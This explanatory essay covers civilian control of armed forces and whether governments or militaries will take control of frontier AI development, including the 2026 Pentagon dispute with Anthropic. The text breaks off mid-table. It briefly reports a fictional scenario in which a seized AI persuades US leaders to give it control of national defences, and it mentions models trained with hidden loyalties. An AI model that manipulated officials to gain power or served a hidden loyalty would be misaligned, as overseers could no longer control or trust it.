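# Military Involvement in Advanced AI Development and Whether Armed Forces Would Defy Civilian Control

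## What civilian control means and how armed forces can defy it

Civilian control means that lawful political authorities, not military officers, decide whether and for what ends the state uses force. Political scientists have studied it since the 1950s, mostly in relation to wars, budgets and coups. They now have a new case to consider because of progress in artificial intelligence. Transformative AI, meaning AI that could change economic and military power as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would be very valuable to whoever controlled it, and armed forces are well placed to buy it, oversee it or take possession of it. Soldiers' current reasons for obeying civilians would partly determine whether they continued to obey.

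Kohn (1997) strictly defines civilian control as a system in which officials outside the professional armed forces make or approve every government decision about national security, in peace as well as war. In Kohn's words, the military exists "to defend society, not to define it". Kohn adds that democracy requires civilian control, though undemocratic countries can have it too.

A force strong enough to protect a society is also strong enough to threaten it. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, called this the "civil–military problematique" in the 1990s, and *Right or Wrong?* (Feaver 2025) still treats it as the field's central concern. The obvious danger is a coup, but *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* (Blankshain 2020) lists others from Feaver's work: a military can drain the treasury, pull the country into wars its people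 do not want, or quietly pursue its own interests. Cutting the military's funding and personnel reduces all of these risks but invites defeat by a foreign enemy. McMahon and Slantchev question whether this trade-off, also called the guardianship dilemma, is as firm as most scholars in the field assume. There is some reason for doubt, since a general who overthrows a government must then face that government's enemies.

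Civilian control requires more than obedience, so it can fail even when the military follows every order. Blankshain cites the political scientist Lindsay Cohn for three conditions: civilians must have the authority and institutions to issue orders, the military must not unduly influence what the orders contain, and the military must carry them out.

### Huntington and Janowitz

Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) proposed that civilians control the military by making officers professionals and giving them wide autonomy over tactics and operations. In return, officers stay out of politics. Huntington called this objective control. He saw officership as a profession with its own expertise (the management of violence), entry standards and a duty to the society it served. Officers may press the military's needs and should advise candidly, but once civilians have decided, officers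 must carry out the decision, however bad it looks from a military point of view. The arrangement is appealing because it limits the military's political power without weakening its ability to fight.

Huntington's theory has several weaknesses. *Agency Theory*, an article assessing Feaver's work for use in African democracies, argues that it is circular. Huntington defines a professional officer corps partly by its readiness to obey legitimate civilians, so the claim that professional officers obey is partly true by definition. The theory avoids this problem if civilians grant autonomy in exchange for obedience, but then it is a theory about incentives. Kohn makes the more practical objection that civilians who stay out of military affairs keep officers out of politics but lose control of military affairs. Abraham Lincoln and Winston Churchill both intervened in operations, apparently to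 good effect, though Blankshain notes that such hand-picked cases cannot prove that autonomy generally does harm. Huntington also predicted that the United States would have to give up much of its liberalism to survive the Cold War, but it survived while becoming more liberal.

Morris Janowitz replied in *The Professional Soldier* (1960) that military decisions cannot be cleanly separated from political ones. He argued that soldiers were coming to resemble a constabulary, working in situations between war and peace, and needed political awareness. Huntington wanted society to move towards the army's values, but Janowitz thought soldiers needed to share many of society's. Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, describes Janowitz's remedy as blended decision-making, in which civilians and officers work through military questions together. Without it, an army isolated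 from society might develop interests at odds with those of the people it protects.

Feaver objects that both rely on officers being willing to submit. Neither gives a defence minister guidance for when that willingness is lacking.

### Feaver's account and a simple formula

Feaver borrowed a model from economics in which a principal (such as an employer) hires an agent (an employee) who knows more about the job and wants slightly different things. In civil–military relations, civilians are the principal and the military is the agent. Feaver calls it "working" when officers do what civilians asked, in the way they asked, and "shirking" when they do what they prefer instead. Shirking ranges from delay to open refusal, and even a busy army is shirking if it is carrying out its own plan.

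*Agency Theory* lists several things that officers want and civilians might not: honour, policies that do not waste soldiers' lives, overwhelming superiority on the battlefield, and freedom from interference. Officers also advise on decisions that affect them, which gives them a conflict of interest.

In simplified form, an officer complies when

p × c > b

where p is the chance that civilians detect and punish disobedience, c is the cost of the punishment to the officer, and b is what the officer gains by disobeying.

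Suppose a president orders a general to close a weapons programme the general favours. Keeping the programme is worth 10 units to the general, and forced retirement at a lower rank would be a loss of 40. If the general puts the chance of detection and punishment at one half, the expected loss from stalling is 0.5 × 40 = 20. That exceeds 10, so the general closes the programme. If the general puts the chance at one fifth, the expected loss is only 8, so the general stalls. The tipping point is the benefit of stalling (b) divided by the loss from punishment (c), here 10/40 = 0.25.

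Feaver differs from the economists mainly on p, the chance that a detected shirker is punished. Standard models assume that an employer who catches a shirker will punish him, but a president may not dare to. If the chance of detection is 0.8 and the chance of punishment after detection is 0.25, the overall chance of punishment is only 0.2, and the general stalls even though he will probably be detected. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compare two American cases in which they see little doubt that insubordination occurred. Harry Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War, but Colin Powell, who scuttled Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly, finished his term as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

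Civilians can change every term of the formula. Audits, hearings, journalists, think tanks and rival services with an interest in reporting disobedience raise the chance of detection. Budget cuts, early retirement and courts-martial increase the punishment. Promoting officers who share the government's aims lowers the gain from disobeying. But closer monitoring also has drawbacks. Blankshain describes research on the planning for Iraq after the 2003 invasion, which found that Donald Rumsfeld's heavy oversight cut short the dialogue that good planning needed. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, expected that officers who lose autonomy to new monitoring technology would bargain harder, though tacitly, over how much a president commits to a crisis.

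The simplified formula leaves out the officer who would be ashamed to disobey even with no chance of discovery, though Feaver's full theory accounts for that sense of honour. The model also assumes that the military accepts the civilians' right to punish it. Without that acceptance, p is close to zero, whatever the law provides. *Agency Theory* argues that the model is still not limited to settled democracies, because outsiders can do some of the punishing. Southern African states, for example, intervened in Lesotho in 1998 in response to a suspected coup. But outside punishment has not always worked. The African Union shut out Mauritania after a coup in 2005, and the coup stood. In 2025, Feaver himself emphasised norms and trust, above all the hard norm that civilians have "the right to be wrong".

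### Forms of defiance, from mild to severe

Kohn, whom Blankshain quotes, observed that officers have many ways to get around civilians without doing anything demonstrably illegal. The rough list below includes these and more serious forms of defiance.

1. Withheld information. Officers frame the options so that only one looks sensible, trim their advice, or forecast disaster for a policy they dislike. Civilians can hardly ever prove it, because honest pessimism looks the same.
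2. Delay. Officers accept the order and then carry it out slowly, or in a way that defeats its purpose. Washington's term is "slow-rolling".
3. Leaks and appeals to legislators. Officers go round the executive to the press, to retired generals or to friends in Congress. In the United States this is murky ground, because Congress has its own constitutional authority over the armed forces, and an officer who testifies under oath owes it a candid answer.
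4. Unauthorised action. An officer does something that civilians have not approved. In March 1951 MacArthur issued a public ultimatum to the Chinese commander while Truman was preparing a ceasefire proposal.
5. Open refusal. An officer or soldier receives an order and says no.
6. Coup. People inside the state, usually officers, illegally seize executive power. Feaver calls this the ultimate in shirking, because the servant becomes the master.

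The severity of a form of defiance doesn't reliably predict how often it happens. The quiet forms are hard to detect, so p is low and officers are tempted to use them even when they have little to gain. Everybody notices a coup, so p becomes the chance that it fails, because if it succeeds nobody is left to punish the plotters.

Obedience can also be dangerous. In a self-coup, an elected or lawful leader illegally seizes powers that belong to other institutions, and may use obedient soldiers to do it.

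### Lawful and unlawful orders

Defying a lawful civilian order weakens civilian control, but refusing an unlawful one can protect it, because civilians' authority comes from the law. Writers disagree about the wide range of orders that are lawful but seem foolish or immoral to the person receiving them. Andrew Milburn, a Marine lieutenant colonel, argued in *Joint Forces Quarterly* that an officer must sometimes disobey a legal order on moral grounds. Kohn called the argument an attack on military professionalism. Feaver goes further than most and rules out even resigning in protest. He would let dissenters only advise privately, testify honestly to Congress and correct the record when civilians misstate their advice.

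US military law strongly favours obedience. The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the armed forces' criminal code, punishes wilful disobedience of lawful orders. Courts may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a soldier disobeys it "at the peril of the subordinate". The order must have a valid military purpose, as the Navy and Marine Corps appeals court restated in *United States v. Hayes* (2025). But a military judge decides whether the order was lawful, and does so after the soldier has refused it. In *United States v. New*, a soldier contested orders to wear United Nations insignia on a deployment to Macedonia. The judge ruled that the mission and the uniform were legal and barred the soldier from arguing otherwise before the court-martial panel. Criminal law is less effective against the most senior officers, for whom dismissal is the more likely sanction. An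 article in Lawfare describes the military justice system's limited means of dealing with a senior officer who disobeys a lawful order from the president or the defense secretary.

The inference of lawfulness does not cover a manifestly unlawful order, one so plainly illegal that a soldier must refuse it. *Brief Overview of the Law of War* (Ney, 2020), a Defense Department memo, tells all service members to refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war. Obedience does not excuse a crime if the soldier knew the order was unlawful, or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. William Calley, the Army lieutenant whose platoon killed villagers at My Lai in 1968, argued that he had followed orders, but the court held that the order he claimed to have received was "palpably illegal" even to the most ignorant soldier in Vietnam, according to an article in War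 on the Rocks.

Most orders are far less clear than that. Maurer (2026), in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, points out that the code neither defines an unlawful order exactly nor makes it a crime to fail to refuse one. A soldier who wrongly refuses an order commits an offence, while one who wrongly obeys is in legal trouble only if the act itself was a crime. In the formula, refusal therefore carries the greater expected penalty. Maurer wants Congress to correct this by making it an offence to fail to disobey an unlawful order.

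Ghiotto (2025) considers the hardest case, Justice Sonia Sotomayor's hypothetical of a president who orders the Navy's SEAL Team 6 to kill a political rival. The president could claim constitutional or congressional authority for the order, and Ghiotto argues that troops lack the tools to recognise such a claim as false. Maurer guesses from experience, since no one has studied the question, that soldiers question an order less when the superior's rank is high, the task is routine and they trust the person giving it. A survey of more than 700 paratroopers from the late 1970s is mildly encouraging. Those most committed to the organisation were the most likely to favour obeying legal orders, including immoral ones, but did not favour obeying definitely illegal ones. However, the survey measured only what soldiers said they believed, years after My Lai and with no superior present.

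Even restating the rule can now lead the government to seek punishment. In November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress reminded troops in a video that they can refuse illegal orders. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and moved to cut his retirement rank and pay. A federal judge blocked the punishment in February 2026. According to Reason's *D.C. Circuit Seems Disinclined To Let Pete Hegseth Punish a Senator* (2026), Hegseth's case relied on *Parker v. Levy*, the 1974 Supreme Court decision that upheld the conviction of an Army doctor who had urged soldiers to disobey deployment orders to Vietnam. Cole's *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth’s bid to punish Mark Kelly* (2026) reported that two of the three appeals judges sounded unpersuaded at the hearing in May. One remarked that the Naval Academy teaches the same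 rule to every cadet.

### Three roles for armed forces in AI development

All of this theory assumes that the military holds most of a society's means of coercion. Brooks argues that this is no longer true. Private groups can launch cyberattacks and spread AI-made disinformation, and the US military depends on Starlink, a satellite network that Elon Musk controls. Transformative AI could further weaken the armed forces' near-monopoly on coercion or restore it. The outcome depends largely on which of three roles they play in developing the technology.

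A customer buys AI from companies that build and own it. Either side can end the relationship, and the state can also bar a supplier. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the AI company Anthropic from military contracts, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A supervisor leaves ownership with the company but sets its security rules, vets its staff or decides who may use its strongest models. An owner holds the computers, the staff and the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the system. The usual comparison for ownership is the US Army's wartime Manhattan Project.

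The Pentagon's officers answer to a civilian secretary. When that secretary cuts off a supplier, civilian control is working as designed, even if the decision is a bad one. The risk comes from the officers, and it depends on their role. Officers who are only customers can slant their reports on how well a product performs, but civilians can check with the company. Officers who supervise can classify what they learn, which makes their shirking less likely to be caught. Officers who run a military-owned system have custody of it, meaning they physically possess it, whether or not they have the authority to order its use. They then have the most to gain from disobeying and are the hardest to catch. Civilians can offset some of this with inspectors who understand the technology and do not depend on the officers for access to it.

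## Whether governments will put advanced AI development under military control

Military officers can take custody of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, only if the state first takes it from the companies. The best-known forecast that the state will do so is Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner had worked on safety at OpenAI and then founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). AGI is AI that equals or beats people at every kind of mental work. In the essay's fourth chapter, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presents this mainly as a prediction and says that whether the project turns out well is a separate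 matter.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. He argues that once officials believe this, they will treat AI more like nuclear weapons than like the internet, and that no government would let a start-up run its most important defence programme.

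The next step in the argument is that private companies can't protect their models from spies. A spy who copies a model's weights has the whole system. To stop a determined Chinese effort, a company would have to vet its researchers, monitor them constantly, move them into secure government facilities and guard its data centres against physical attack. Aschenbrenner thinks only the state can do all this, and that discovering Chinese spies inside the labs could well trigger a government takeover. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab already. It also warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure, which weakens the argument that government control would fix the labs' poor security.

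Aschenbrenner also argues that a company's chief executive should not command a weapon of this kind, because once AI has replaced most of a lab's staff, the chief executive could overthrow the government without any employee's help. He says the state, by contrast, has safeguards, including courts, elections, a tested chain of command and generals who refuse illegal orders. His case for a government project therefore assumes that civilian control and officers' respect for the law would survive it.

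Safety is another reason, because companies race each other and he doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up when the situation changes every week. He imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because of ambiguous safety tests, just as they receive intelligence that China has stolen the weights. Finally, he thinks the United States will need a government project to beat authoritarian rivals to superintelligence, and then to stop hostile states and terrorist groups from using their own superintelligence to build new weapons.

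Aschenbrenner expects the state to act late and then very fast. In early 2020 few American officials took Covid seriously, but within weeks Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The government moved more slowly on the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein's letter reached Franklin Roosevelt in 1939, but Enrico Fermi received only about $6,000 for early research, and the full effort began in December 1941. He predicts that officials in Washington will start asking whether they need an AGI Manhattan Project around 2026 or 2027, that a few hundred researchers will have moved to a secure site by 2028, and that superintelligence will arrive by 2030.

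Researchers would not necessarily join the army. Aschenbrenner thinks the labs might "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, or work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He notes that private firms make parts for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one, so even his project would give private companies an unusually large role in developing a weapon of mass destruction.

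As of December 2026, part of Aschenbrenner's forecast looks right. He predicted a frightening demonstration, possibly of AI hacking, and one has occurred. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability, and the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly used it to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. The government responded in June with an executive order that gave it voluntary access to new models for 30 days before release. The forecast has two years left to run, so it is too early to call it wrong, but so far the demonstration has done less to push the government toward a national project than he expected.

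### Other calls for a national programme

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI in the first of its 32 recommendations. All 12 members of the commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, voted for the report. But they voted on all the recommendations together, so the vote is weak evidence of how strongly each member supported this one.

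The commission wanted the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give the AI industry a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that determines which orders suppliers must fill first. The proposal called for the Manhattan Project's urgency and budget, but private companies would have done the work without Army management.

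Some writers at military institutions want a larger role for their profession. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, argues that the military must advise policymakers, companies and universities on dangers that existing strategy cannot handle. The article opens with an imagined future in which the Supreme Court permits a government takeover of AI companies and the US government seizes OpenAI in 2027. The seized system later persuades American leaders to give it control of the country's defences, and a war between American and Chinese AI wrecks civilisation within hours. The scenario does not favour a takeover, and Zweibelson asks for influence over how others understand the danger, not for military control of AI. AI 2027, a forecast written as a story in 2025, also depicts the White House forming close ties with a single leading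 company.

Calls for public ownership also come from people with no wish to strengthen the military. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman objects to leaving AI, which he calls a weapon of mass destruction, in the hands of oligarchs. The companies might even ask the state to intervene. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both want more government involvement, though neither has proposed nationalisation. Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, claims that they want the state to take over their companies' legal liabilities and stabilise their finances. Karp is hardly neutral, but governments do take over companies to rescue them, and Aschenbrenner's forecast omits that possibility.

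### Why the state might not need to take over

The Manhattan Project needed public money because atomic bombs had no commercial market, whereas AI companies already have customers and investors. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats Aschenbrenner's figure that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4 per cent of GDP at their peak, or about $100 billion a year today. That is roughly what backers had promised to invest each year in Stargate, a single private data-centre venture. The companies also have the researchers and the chips. A takeover could lead researchers to resign, and would start long disputes over compensation, liability and intellectual property while rivals kept working.

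The Cairo Review therefore expects soft nationalisation, in which the government directs private AI companies through contracts, security rules and legal powers without taking ownership. The government would first collect safety-test results, incident reports and information about who has large computing clusters. It would then attach conditions to risky releases and decide who may use the strongest models. Later, labs would develop some models in classified facilities and reserve computing power for the state. The AI industry would come to resemble the arms industry, with private owners, security-cleared staff and priority for the government in an emergency. Seizure would become a serious option only if these measures failed or after a crisis.

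According to the same account, four events could speed this up: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Military dependence seems the most likely of the four to develop unnoticed, because each contract that creates it is an ordinary purchase.

Much of the disagreement is about which older technology AI resembles. Aschenbrenner compares it with nuclear weapons. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the comparison because people also use his company's chips for video games and medical imaging. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central control. If AI is more like computers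 and the telephone, such calls are poor evidence that governments will take control of it. But AI companies themselves say their models could aid cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons, which makes the nuclear comparison easier for officials to accept.

### Legal powers and their limits

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, is the most obvious tool for compelling an AI company. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) describes how presidents of both parties have turned it into a general means of intervening in the economy. Congress has to renew the law periodically. As of February 2026, it was due to expire that September, but Donald Trump was still invoking it on October 22, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

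Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February 2026, when the company refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) shows that the government's power under the Act depends on what it demands.

- Priority is the easy case. The government can require a company to serve it before other customers, and agencies do this routinely.
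- Removing contractual restrictions is harder. The government could say that Claude without usage rules is the same product on different terms, and the Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could answer that the rules are part of the product and that it sells no other version. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the wording slightly favours the government.
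- Forced retraining is the weakest claim, because a retrained model looks like a new product. The Act does not clearly let the government order things a company doesn't make, and courts distrust sweeping powers that rest on vague statutes. A company might also argue that training is a form of speech, which the First Amendment protects.

The government has hardly used the powers behind the last two demands since the Korean War. The Act is also much better suited to taking over data centres than to keeping researchers. It exempts contracts of employment, so a president who commandeered a lab's computers could not use the Act to make the researchers stay. jhallard argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that labs, with their land, turbines and computing power, increasingly resemble heavy industry, and the government has usually used the Act to redirect physical capital.

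Threatening to use the Act may be enough. A company that disobeys faces criminal penalties, so it would probably comply under protest and ask a court for urgent relief. Such threats are politically risky, though, because the Act lapses unless Congress renews it. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that turning it on American companies would destroy its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

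Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before technology leaves the country, or before a company shares it with a foreign citizen inside the United States. Since the labs have customers abroad and many foreign researchers, this gives officials something close to a veto over a release. Lawfare reported that the department used these controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models, which returned on July 1. But export controls can only prohibit actions, so officials cannot use them to make a company build a model for the government or hand one over.

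The government can use contracts to demand almost anything of a company that wants its business. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. A supplier can refuse and lose the sale, but the government can also penalize it in other ways. When Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) predicted in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* that the designation would not hold up in court. An appeals court upheld it in September, which is a reason to be wary of confident claims about what courts will forbid.

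Outright seizure faces a firmer legal obstacle. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills as a strike was about to stop production. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no power to do so. Congress had not authorised the seizure and had declined to grant a similar power five years earlier, and Truman's position as commander in chief did not give him that power either. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion became the standard test. Under it, a president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's approval, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. The Defense Production Act then allowed the government to requisition property, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions, and that power lapsed in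 1953.

A president who seized an AI company by decree would therefore probably lose in court, even in wartime. Congress could authorise a seizure, but the Constitution would then require fair compensation, which could be very large. OpenAI was recently seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A court victory might not fully undo a seizure, however. The Court took about eight weeks to rule against Truman, and the owners got their steel mills back. The government could easily copy a model's weights in that time, and no judge could be sure of recovering every copy.

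### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with a great deal of uncertainty, that the government probably should not bring all Western AGI development into one project, even if it could.

A single project would remove the race between Western companies, which gives them a reason to neglect safety. But companies also compete to look responsible and examine each other's systems, and regulation might slow the race without a merger. The effect on the race with China is uncertain. Pooling the West's chips might lengthen the American lead and leave time to pause at the most dangerous stage. It might also prompt China to pool its own chips, and a project that politicians had justified as a race would be hard to slow down. Bureaucracy could offset some of the gain from pooling chips.

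Whether a single project would be more secure than several is similarly uncertain. It would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government protection. But it would also be a more attractive target, and if it grew large enough, it would have as many people and buildings to protect as several companies. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government could not secure several labs, but says it has no special expertise in this.

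Forethought's deciding concern is that a single project would concentrate power. Rival labs employ people with the skill and motive to expose each other's wrongdoing, and competition pushes labs to sell their best models instead of hoarding them. A single project would lose both checks and would be closer to the president. A small group could more easily keep the strongest system for itself, or train it to have a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden tendency to serve particular people. In Feaver's terms, disobedience would be less likely to be detected and more rewarding.

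Aschenbrenner would reply that laws and institutions keep nuclear weapons in check, not giving several companies their own arsenals. That is a fair point about nuclear weapons, but an AI system could do the work of the inspectors, lawyers and officers those institutions depend on. Forethought considers protections such as limits on what the project may do and a requirement to let private companies sell access to the project's models, but it has seen no plan strong enough to bind the project once it is powerful. Forethought's conclusion also depends on a fairly low estimate, under 10 per cent, of the chance that misaligned AI causes catastrophe. Someone who thought that danger was much greater, and that a single project would reduce it, could reasonably accept more concentrated power.

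Forethought doesn't regard a merger as inevitable either. If training a leading model costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two companies that split the market would earn $125 billion each and cover their costs, though competition would lower prices and thin that margin. Antitrust law also discourages monopoly, and governments can pursue security through contracts. *The International AGI Project Series* (Forethought, 2026) explores a project shared between governments, which might spread power more widely, but Forethought does not currently plan to continue that work.

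### Civilian agencies and uniformed services

Forecasts that the "military" will take over AI development often conflate control by the armed forces with control by civilian agencies. Aschenbrenner refers to the national security state, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies almost interchangeably, though he also suggests that the Senate should confirm the main officials of a government AI project. A general ran the Manhattan Project, but a modern version could belong to the Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons under civilian management.

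So far, civilians have more control over AI development than the military does. The Commerce Department runs export controls and houses the government's centre for testing AI models. The Cairo Review describes the June restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 as an improvised decision that probably involved Commerce, intelligence agencies and White House officials, after a warning from Amazon's cloud business. The NSA is part of the Defense Department and is usually led by a general or admiral, but it employs many civilians and mainly does intelligence work. The defense secretary, who made the threats against Anthropic, is also a civilian.

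The uniformed services mainly use advanced AI rather than develop it. The Pentagon plans to set up a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, although support in Congress seems uncertain, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY '26*. Such a command could give officers custody of AI-controlled weapons without involving them in training frontier models. That would still be some cause for concern, because an officer who wanted to defy a president would have more immediate use for working drones than for a research laboratory.

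### What would count as evidence

The forecasts predict different things, and some of them will soon be checkable.

- A single national project would need a law from Congress or a very large appropriation, followed by a merger of leading labs and the movement of their researchers to secure sites. If none of this has happened by the end of 2028, Aschenbrenner's forecast will have failed on its own timetable.
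- Under soft nationalisation, voluntary testing becomes compulsory, lab staff need security clearances and the state gets first call on computing power, while the companies go on selling to the public.
- For uniformed control, the thing to watch is who possesses the weights. Officers would run the training sites, military budgets would pay for the training, and the companies would lose the ability to withdraw or change a model.
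- Companies would still be independent if one of them publicly refused a government demand and kept its chips, its contracts and its freedom to release models.

Government shareholdings in AI companies would be weak evidence of military control. Trump has said he might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, on the model of the 2025 deal in which the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel and received no board seat. Secrecy is a bigger problem for judging the forecasts. The Manhattan Project was hidden from most of Congress and even from the vice president. A modern project's data centres would be harder to hide, but officials could quietly classify part of a private lab's work, and outsiders might see no change.

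## What the US government and armed forces have done with frontier AI since 2025

Since mid-2025, the US armed forces have mostly remained customers for frontier AI, but the government now demands much more of the companies that sell to it. Civilians made nearly all of those demands, and military officers mostly received instructions.

### From pilot contracts to an "AI-first" force

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each was worth up to $200 million, according to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*. The office wanted AI agents, which carry out whole tasks instead of only answering questions. Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype agreement. Together, the contracts could cost at most $800 million, far less than private investors were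 putting into the labs, so the department was buying models rather than funding their development.

Anthropic was ahead of other AI companies in classified work. Intelligence and defence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a dedicated version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. A Pentagon security agency had vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest public account of what later went wrong, describes these facts as undisputed.

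In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to its 3 million military and civilian personnel, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth set out a strategy in a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself. He told every part of the department to become "AI-first" and required suppliers to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release. A Barrier Removal Board, meeting monthly, could waive any requirement not set by statute, including rules on testing. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means making an AI system do what people intend. He also ordered the "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

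The memorandum put civilians in charge and mostly gave officers assignments. The leaders of its seven main projects had to show their progress every month to two civilians, the deputy secretary and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. An office that refused to share its data had seven days to justify the refusal to Michael. Each service chief and combatant commander had 30 days to appoint someone to lead on AI, and the Joint Staff had to name a senior official who would report to Hegseth every quarter on how the services were changing how they fought. Military exercises that made no meaningful use of AI could lose funding.

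Hegseth told officers to rethink their tactics around a particular technology and had civilians measure the results. Huntington would have disliked this, because under his model of objective control civilians leave tactics to officers. This intrusive form of civilian control is closer to the accounts of Kohn and Feaver.

Congress supplied money and otherwise followed the executive branch's lead. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) traces the strategy to an executive order of April 2025 and the White House's AI Action Plan that July, both of which preceded Congress's annual defence law. The paper also reports that the department missed its own July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations and has made no statement about the projects' progress. Nothing public suggests that officers deliberately held the projects up, and technology projects often run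 late even when everyone is trying hard.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The "any lawful use" clause had already caused a disagreement with Anthropic. In fall 2025, while the department was discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, it told Anthropic to remove all restrictions on the model's use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

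Both restrictions had applied to Anthropic's defence work from the beginning. By January 2026, the policy for that work allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations. The restrictions were only contractual, and Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude Gov or enforce the policy by technical means.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his reasons in emails to Michael between December and March. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law gives Americans little protection against such surveillance. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

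The government's case was mainly about authority. Hegseth told Amodei on February 24 that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that the department's other vendors would never hold a veto over it. Trump wrote that decisions about how to fight belong to the commander in chief and his appointees. This argument applies the principle of civilian control to a company, whereas theorists usually apply it to generals. Michael's complaint was more practical. He said Anthropic had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either restriction, which would be hard to do in the middle of a battle.

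Hegseth told Anthropic that there were many other vendors, but the department had authorised only one frontier AI company for its most highly classified networks. It raised the number to eight on May 1, according to Kane and Chaudhry. With a single supplier, the department had good reason to worry about that supplier's conditions, but it could have found more suppliers without punishing the one it had.

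Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He wrote that the company accepted that the department makes military decisions but could not "in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and forbade every military contractor, supplier and partner to do any business with Anthropic.

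Civilian agencies obeyed within hours, before the paperwork was done. Michael finished a four-page memo on the risk on March 2, and Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The courts reached opposite results, and much of the difference comes from the wording of the laws.

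| | California case | Washington case |
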